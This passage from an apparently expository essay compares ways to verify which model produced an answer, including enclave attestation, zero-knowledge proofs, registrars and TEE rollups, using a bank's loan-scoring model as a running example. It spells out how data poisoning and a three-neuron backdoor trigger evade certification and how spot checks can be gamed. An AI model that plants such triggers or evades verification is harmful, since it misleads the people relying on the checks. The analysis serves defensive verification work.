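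*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) is designed to record a model's whole history, from data collection to deployment. Software running alongside each step hashes the step's inputs and outputs and signs a record with a key generated in an enclave. Each record also contains the hashes of the signed records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the links back from the finished model as far as necessary. The records go into a public log that nobody can rewrite without leaving evidence.

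Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) took up to 8% longer in the Atlas prototype. Spoczynski and colleagues call their performance tests preliminary and acknowledge that GPU attestation was still incomplete. Their design also relies on the operators of the log and the verification service to be honest, so a firm that ran both could approve the history of its own model.

### A step outside the enclave

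The chain of signed steps breaks wherever one step's output differs from the next step's input. Asokan calls this a "property disconnect". The usual cause is preprocessing, in which developers clean and reformat the raw data before training.

Suppose the firm has 100,000 loan records, and an enclave signs a statement that 48% of them concern women. An employee then removes 10,000 records on an ordinary server, and a second enclave signs a statement that it trained the model on the remaining 90,000. Both statements are true, but neither links the two datasets. The share of women in the training data could have fallen to about 42% if the employee removed only women's records, so the bank can't assume that the 48% figure describes the data used to train the model.

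The firm can repair this kind of gap by repeating the cleaning in an enclave. If the cleaning program always gives the same output, the new file's hash will match the one listed in the training statement, which completes the chain. Alternatively, an enclave can recompute the statistics from the cleaned file.

A gap at the training step is much harder to repair. If the firm trained the model on an ordinary server, repeating the training in an enclave will usually give different weights, because training depends on random choices and on how the hardware rounds. The firm would have to use the new model or accept that it can't attest to how the old one was trained. The same gap is common in fine-tuning, because firms often start from a downloaded model. An enclave can sign a statement that a base model with one hash became a fine-tuned model with another, but it can't show how somebody else made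 the base model.

A chain may also look complete but begin too late. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that their log helps reveal omissions, which is true if the verifier knows which steps to expect. But if an employee removes records before the first signed step, the log will have no gap to show it.

### Proving origin without a chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof can in principle cover training, so that nobody has to trust a chip. Proving is slow, however, because the circuit must include every update to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a proving time of 882 seconds for one such system, Kaizen, on a single training step of an image model with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about ten days to prove.

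Their own system is much faster because it proves a model's test result rather than its training, despite the "proof of training" in its title. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and an acceptable range of results. The trainer then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. Finally, the trainer proves the result that the committed model gets on those texts.

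This is a good way to test a secret model, but it doesn't establish for certain where the model came from, since stolen weights would pass just as easily. A good result on medical texts suggests that the model has learned from medical writing, but many different datasets could have produced that result. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. The proof also uses an integer copy of the weights, and how that copy relates to the released checkpoint remains an open question.

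Proving reportedly takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. Each figure covers a single text of 512 tokens. At 50 seconds per text, without savings from combining texts, a test with 500 texts would take about seven hours.

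*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) addresses the training dataset directly. In its main example, a doctor asks a language model about a hospital's patients and wants to know that the answer comes from a model trained on the hospital's approved records. An authority signs a description of the dataset, the model's owner commits to the weights, and a proof accompanying the answer links them. The paper reports generating proofs in under a second.

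It achieves this speed by not proving each training step. Namazi and colleagues instead offer what they call "statistical guarantees" that the weights could only have come from training that included the claimed data. This is weaker than a full proof of training. It is also weaker than their claim that only a model trained on approved data could have given the answer, because exposure to one dataset doesn't rule out exposure to others. For example, a credit model trained on both approved loan records and a purchased list of postcodes would still have been exposed to the approved records.

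A full proof of training can show that a model was trained on a dataset with a certain hash, but it doesn't show that the data came from an approved source. Training in an enclave has the same weakness, so in both cases the bank needs somebody who knows where the dataset came from to sign it.

### A poisoned dataset with a perfect record

Suppose the firm buys its 100,000 loan records from a data broker, and a dishonest employee there adds 500 invented loans to borrowers with large debts and several missed payments, all marked as repaid in full. The firm's enclave hashes the file, trains on it and signs the result. Every statement in the chain is true, but the model is now too lenient with applicants who have large debts and several missed payments.

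Signed statistics would probably not reveal the invented loans. If 6% of the original borrowers defaulted, adding the invented loans lowers the default rate only to 5.97%. Duddu and colleagues leave judgements about a dataset's quality and source to outside certifiers, because no computation on the file can establish that a loan existed.

Atlas is designed to catch poisoning that happens after a trusted party has recorded the data's hash, because the next comparison will fail. To catch earlier changes, the firm needs signatures from closer to the source. The credit bureau could sign each loan record, and the training program could reject any record without a valid signature. That would exclude invented loans, but the broker could still leave out genuine borrowers who defaulted. To prevent that, the bureau would also have to sign the complete list of records that belong in the dataset.

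If someone later discovers the poisoning, the bank can still use the chain to find every model trained on a file with that hash, without asking the firm, and stop using those models.

### A certified model with a hidden trigger

A *trigger* is an unusual input that makes a model behave in a way the trigger's designer planned and the model's users don't expect. Poisoned training data can teach a model such behaviour, but a dishonest developer can also write it directly into the weights.

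The loan model needs only three extra neurons. Assume that income, missed payments and debt are all whole numbers from 0 to 99, and combine them into one number:

s = x₁ + 100x₂ + 10,000x₃

Each of the million possible credit files has its own value of s. An applicant with an income of 10, four missed payments and a debt of 37 has s = 370,410. The developer adds this to the score:

40 × ReLU(s − 370,409) − 80 × ReLU(s − 370,410) + 40 × ReLU(s − 370,411)

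The sum is 40 for that one file and zero for every other file. The applicant's score therefore rises from −13 to 27, above the bank's cut-off of 10, and nobody else's score changes. An accomplice who knew the trigger could borrow or repay money until their credit file matched it.

If the checkpoint already contained these neurons when the risk team examined it, the hash matches, the enclave builds the right circuit, and the proof of the score of 27 is valid. Testing is unlikely to help, because a test with 10,000 different files chosen at random has a 1% chance of including the trigger. In *zkLLMPoT*, the test texts are chosen late, which stops a trainer from preparing for the test but doesn't make a rare trigger easier to find.

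Anyone who read this small model's weights would notice the large numbers in the three neurons. In a network with millions of weights, the same behaviour could be spread across so many of them that no neuron would stand out.

The certificate does limit the damage in two ways. The firm can't add a trigger after the examination without changing the checkpoint's hash. And if an analyst finds the trigger in August, the bank knows that every score it accepted under that certified key came from the affected model. It can search the loans with those scores for the accomplice's file without having to work out which version was in use on which day.

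### One weight apart

A hash comparison can also flag a trivial difference. Suppose the firm retrains its model and only the weight for missed payments changes, from −0.45 to −0.46. For an applicant with an income of 10, four missed payments and a debt of 15, the score falls from 2.7 to 2.66. The cut-off is 2.5, so both versions approve the loan.

The two checkpoints have unrelated hashes because a good hash function changes about half its output bits after any change to the input, however small. The bank therefore can't tell from the hashes whether this was an adjustment or a completely new model.

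Different checkpoints may still round to the same weights. At ρ = 2, both −0.45 and −0.46 become −2. The two certificates then list different checkpoints but the same quantised weights and circuit. With Halo2, they also list the same verification key if the enclave used the same compiler and setup parameters. A bank that compares only checkpoint hashes would reject a circuit it has already approved. At ρ = 20, the weights become −471,859 and −482,345, and the circuits differ too.

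The bank still shouldn't ignore the mismatch, because models that reach the same decision on most applicants can reach different decisions on a few. For an applicant with an income of 8, seven missed payments and a debt of 2, the old checkpoint outputs 2.55 and approves the loan, while the new one outputs 2.48 and refuses it.

An enclave could give the bank more useful evidence than two unrelated hashes. It could load both checkpoints, compare them, and sign a statement that they differ in one weight by 0.01. It could also run both on the risk team's test files and sign a count of the decisions that changed. The bank could set a rule in advance, for example that a new checkpoint needs a full review if it changes more than one decision in 10,000.

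## Other ways to identify the weights, and what each costs

To tie a proof to a named checkpoint, someone has to convert the checkpoint into the numbers the proof uses and publish a short value that fixes them. In the enclave protocol, a program on a chip does the conversion and the chip attests to the program. The customer, an outside registrar, or the scoring firm itself can also do the conversion. Some services skip the proof and run the whole model in an enclave. These methods differ in whom the bank has to trust, whether the firm can keep its weights secret, and how much computation they take.

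### Recomputing the commitment

Suppose the scoring firm also sells summaries of applicants' letters and uses Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights that anyone can download, to write them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for models of this kind. A deterministic program turns the released weights into 8-bit integers, and a registry publishes two values with the model: a commitment to the integer weights, and a hash of all other constants, including scaling exponents, biases and the lookup tables that replace functions such as the exponential.

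A cheating server could do as much damage by changing the constants as by changing the weights. If the loan score passed through a lookup table with 9 in every entry, every applicant would score 9 whatever the weights were. Solberg therefore warns that the server must never supply either value. The bank doesn't have to trust the registry, because anyone with the released checkpoint and the conversion program can recompute both values.

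As with Bionetta's public weights, an enclave certificate for this commitment would be only a convenience. It would save the bank from downloading roughly 64 GB, at two bytes per weight, and converting the file. This would help a phone, which can't do the conversion. If the certificate and the bank's own calculation disagreed, the bank should trust the calculation, which doesn't depend on a chip maker's keys. A commitment that many people have recomputed is also better evidence than a certificate, since one honest person who gets a different result can show everyone else the error.

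Sable suits only open weights, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. It stores a column of 2²³ weights in an encoded form twice as long, and any half of the encoded symbols is enough to reconstruct the column. Each proof reveals 153 groups of four symbols, chosen at random from 2²² groups. After T proofs, a customer can expect to have seen this fraction of them:

1 − e^(−153T / 2²²)

It reaches one half when T is about 19,000. At 3,000 proofs a quarter, the bank could reconstruct the model after about 19 months.

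A customer with a powerful machine can check the server's work without a proof. *FlashProve-Next* describes an earlier method, TOPLOC, in which the server sends 258 bytes of intermediate results for every 32 tokens (units of text) and the customer checks them by running the model once over the finished text. *Maverick* (2026) describes a scheme in which the customer delegates multiplications to the server and checks them, so the server does no work beyond the inference. For Qwen3-32B, the customer's machine has to hold a 31 GB copy of the weights. Neither method would work for a firm that keeps its weights secret.

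### A registrar who sees the weights

In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, a publisher submits a model's architecture and weights to a registrar before anyone sends a request. The registrar checks that the weights fit the declared structure and lie within set bounds. It then commits to each of the eight weight tables in every block of the network and publishes an identifier for the model. The server must open those commitments in each proof.

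The client has to trust the registrar and also a separate worker that does some of the computationally heavy checking, because the guarantee fails if the worker and the server collude. The scheme also treats the factors that normalise a transformer's values as public inputs, without proving that they are correct. In the experiments, these factors came from the original networks. A server that chose its own factors could get a valid proof of a wrong answer unless somebody checked them separately.

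The scheme assumes a public model and provides no confidentiality, but a registrar could also handle secret weights if the firm agreed to show them to one outsider. The registrar would run the conversion program on an ordinary computer, add a random blinding value to the commitment so that nobody could test guesses about the weights against it, and sign the result with its own key. The registrar could be an accounting firm, or the bank's risk team under a confidentiality agreement.

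The bank would then rely on people instead of a chip. People can leak weights, take bribes and mix up files. But a registrar can refuse a model that looks suspicious, and can keep a copy of the checkpoint so that someone can repeat the conversion in a dispute years later. If the risk team already holds the checkpoint from its spring examination, registration requires little more than running the program, and an enclave seems unnecessary. The enclave is more useful if the firm let the team test the model and record its hash but not keep a copy.

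### Committed weights in the witness

The scoring firm can also keep its weights in the witness and commit to them, as in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024). Newer systems apply the same idea to much larger models.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models, which score the answers of other language models. A reward model returns one number, like a credit model, and its owner may want to keep it secret. The returned package ties the proof to the request, the commitment to the weights, the numerical settings and the version of the verifier. In the paper's tests, an ordinary proof without those ties stayed valid after six kinds of substitution in the details around it, which is the bank's problem of a valid proof that belongs to another loan. The *VRMaaS* checks rejected all six.

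The prototype took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to produce a complete package for models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and an auditor needed 1.94 to 5.11 seconds to check it. The proof begins after the software has turned the text into numbers, so somebody still has to confirm that those numbers came from the text in the request, just as the bank needs the credit bureau's commitment to connect the inputs to an applicant.

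In *FlashProve-Next*, the provider publishes a single commitment, called model_id, to the weights it serves, their number formats, its hidden instructions and its rule for choosing words. The design lets the provider open this commitment in any number of proofs without gradually revealing the weights. FlashProve, an earlier system that Solberg attributes to Anthropic, also hides the weights, but it can use one commitment for at most 688,127 batches of requests.

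Neither VRMaaS nor FlashProve-Next shows which checkpoint a commitment came from. VRMaaS assumes that somebody registered the right one, and FlashProve-Next relies on the provider's official identifier.

An enclave can close this gap without writing any constants into a circuit. It would hash and quantise the checkpoint as before, then list the commitment in its certificate in place of the verification key. A firm that retrains every night could then keep the same circuit, proving key and verification key, though each new commitment would need its own certificate.

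### The whole model in an enclave

The firm could instead run the model inside an enclave that signs every answer. The weights stay secret and nobody has to write a circuit, but the bank has to trust the hardware for each one.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues at DGrid AI, 2025) adds occasional proofs to this arrangement, for a blockchain network in which strangers rent out NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A user accepts an answer as soon as its attestation report checks out. Random spot checks then require a zero-knowledge proof for some answers, and outsiders can challenge any answer they believe is wrong. An operator caught cheating loses a deposit.

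The design identifies the model by the enclave's measurement. That measurement covers the program but not the weights, which the program loads afterwards, so it identifies the weights only if the program contains their hash and rejects weights that don't match it. The proposed report data doesn't identify the weights, because it consists of a hash of the question, a hash of the answer and a nonce. These three values also don't fit in the 64 bytes available, which two SHA-256 hashes already fill. A developer would do better to use a single hash of all three values and the hash of the weights.

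The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If a cheat gains G when it succeeds, loses L when somebody detects it, and faces a chance P of detection, it doesn't pay when

(1 − P) × G < P × L

With P at 1%, the deposit must exceed 99 times the gain. But the paper's pseudocode triggers a check on about 1% of batches and proves only one answer from each checked batch. If an operator cheats on one answer in a batch of 100, that answer has a 0.01% chance of being checked, and the deposit would have to exceed 9,999 times the gain.

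Proving 1% of all answers would restore the better odds but add computation. Chan and colleagues put the computation for a proof at far more than 1,000 times that for the inference. Even at 1,000 times, proving 1% of answers would multiply the average computation by about 11, although most users wouldn't have to wait for the extra work. With a prover that takes 50 times as long as the model, the proofs would add about half as much computation as the inference itself. The paper's claim of 99% of normal throughput comes from simulations.

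Challenges from outsiders help mainly with open models. A challenger has to repeat the computation, which needs both the weights and the question. A firm that keeps its weights secret won't supply them.

### Measured costs

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) describes a system for proving a language model's answers without revealing its weights. The first row of the table shows how long zkGPT took when Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) timed it on their own machine for *zkComposer*. The figures for FlashProve come from *Maverick* and *FlashProve-Next*, and those for the other two systems come from their own developers' timings.

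| System | Model and hardware | Proving time | Compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 on 192 processor cores with 755 GB of memory | 147.7 s for 64 tokens | 94.55 ms to generate them, a ratio of about 1,560 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 GPU | 58.8 s for one token after a prompt of 1,024 | 71 to 93 times the prefill time |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times |
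| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B on one RTX 6000D GPU | About 570 s for one reply | 5.54 s to generate it, a ratio of about 103 |

The ratios have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The FlashProve figure compares the time per GPU with *prefill*, the step in which a language model reads its prompt, on a server with eight H100s. FlashProve-Next compares its prover with a GPU that answers one request at a time, which is inefficient and so makes the proof's relative overhead look smaller.

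By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the prompt, while a Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the rule for stopping. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are about 18.8 MB, compared with 134.8 MiB for Sable's. Batching reduces FlashProve's time to about nine seconds per prompt of 1,024 tokens, based on a rate Solberg quotes of 111 tokens per second in batches of 24.

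Adding processors doesn't necessarily make proving faster. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads because the processors were waiting for memory. Their system, zkComposer, splits the proof into parts that different processors can make at the same time, and joins the parts with commitments to the values at each boundary between them. It was up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT. With a speed-up of that size, making the proof would still take more than 200 times as long as computing the answer.

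Enclaves add far less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs under Intel TDX. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, but standard software with its usual settings lost 30% to 40%. Most of that difference comes from the encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to every command. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times.

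Both researchers work at Confidential.ai. They measured speed but didn't test whether the protection holds, and they left out the time for attestation and for starting the virtual machine. Older chips show a similar pattern. On an H100, *FlashProve-Next* cites a loss of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one, which is close to the 15% that Chan and colleagues assume. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the penalty on an H200 also shrinks as prompts and batches grow. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput, though the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

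The enclave is the better choice for a language model that answers the public all day, because its overhead is a few per cent rather than a factor of 40 or more. The difference hardly matters for the loan model, which is very small, and a firm that makes 3,000 proofs a quarter can wait for each one.

### Proving one model and serving another

Most of these proofs, like those for the certified loan circuit, cover an integer *surrogate* of the model, while production systems serve language models in floating point.

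Floating-point numbers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may change the order when it handles a different number of requests at once, so the same weights and prompt can produce different text on different days.

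A circuit could reproduce one particular order of floating-point operations, but proving it would be extremely slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving the main matrix multiplications for a single token would take 33.87 hours for one block of a language model, or about 67 days for all 48 blocks. The integer version was measured at 95.46 seconds for one block. The floating-point estimate is extrapolated from eight columns of each matrix's output, but the method would be impractical even if the estimate were much too high.

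The integer versions lose some accuracy. The most likely next word differs from the original model's at 13.7% of positions for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, and at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions for FlashProve on two sets of text. Liao and colleagues' integer reward models matched the originals on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between two answers. A different word isn't always worse, and Sable's versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

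Even harmless differences between the two versions cause problems if the firm serves one and proves the other. If each word had an independent 86.3% chance of matching, ten words in a row would match only 23% of the time. An honest operator in Chan and colleagues' network could then fail a spot check and lose its deposit. *FlashProve-Next* also points out that failures to produce a proof can reveal something about the hidden values inside the model.

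The firm can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model, as Solberg requires. This would suit the loan model, where enough precision makes the rounding error negligible. FlashProve-Next instead lets the provider serve the original model and records intermediate values as it runs. The proof then checks a random sample of steps. Each check starts from the recorded inputs to that step and allows a margin for rounding, so small errors don't build up across steps.

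At the default setting, this sampling lets a provider skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. The check takes 105 samples from each of three pools. If at least half of a pool is bad, one attempt passes with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and the chance that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts passes is at most about 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples in all and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The timing in the table is for a setup that uses only 153 samples and needs random numbers from an outside source.

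An enclave that runs the whole model has no such mismatch, because it signs the floating-point answer that the customer receives, and nobody has to reproduce that answer later. An enclave that only builds a circuit lacks this advantage.

### The argument over chip vendors

*FlashProve-Next* assumes that both the provider and the chip maker might cheat. It objects that attestation depends on a vendor's keys and on particular GPUs, and it rejects signed receipts from the provider because they come from the party under suspicion. Proofs also stay reliable longer than attestation reports. Solberg notes that anyone can check a proof at any later time without the weights, whereas a stolen key can cast doubt on every report that nobody logged in time.

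Supporters can point to an enclave's speed and the range of software it can run. One report from an enclave can cover the hidden instructions, safety filters and tools around a model. A proof system would have to express each of these as equations. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, confidential computing uses features already present in modern processors and some AI chips.

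Using a proof system instead of trusting a company still means trusting software as well as mathematics. According to Solberg, FlashProve has machine-checked proofs for its protocol but only tests for the programs that implement it. FlashProve-Next, the work of one independent researcher, lists a complete zero-knowledge argument for its newest version as unfinished. These gaps are easier to close than a hardware flaw, since anyone can read the code and correct it without replacing a chip. For now, a bank that adopted such a system would be relying on very new software.

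Anthropic has worked on both. The same workshop page quotes its commitment to prototype "provable inference", which would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. Anthropic's post on confidential inference gives two reasons for using enclaves: to protect the weights from theft and to keep users' data private. Both reasons concern secrecy, and a proof of the answer can't replace protected memory for that purpose.

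The bank should decide which attackers it fears, including the provider itself, before it chooses a method, because a provider that hosts its own enclave could forge a certificate. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI models in use and finds that 15 already have a commercial technical basis, but that readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari lists subverted attestation and lies about which model is running among the threats from an uncooperative company, and rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state.

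| Situation | Method that fits best | Whom the customer must trust | Who sees the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Recompute the commitment, then check proofs or rerun the model | Whoever reviewed the conversion program and the proof system | Everyone | One conversion, plus a proof or a second run for each answer |
| Secret weights with an independent auditor | The auditor registers a blinded commitment, and each answer comes with a proof | The auditor, and the proof system's reviewers | The firm and the auditor | One registration, plus a proof for each answer |
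| Secret weights on the provider's own hardware | Committed weights with proofs, and an enclave certificate only if a neutral company hosts the build | The provider, for the link to a named checkpoint, unless a neutral host builds the certificate | The firm | A proof for each answer, plus one hosted build per model for the certificate |
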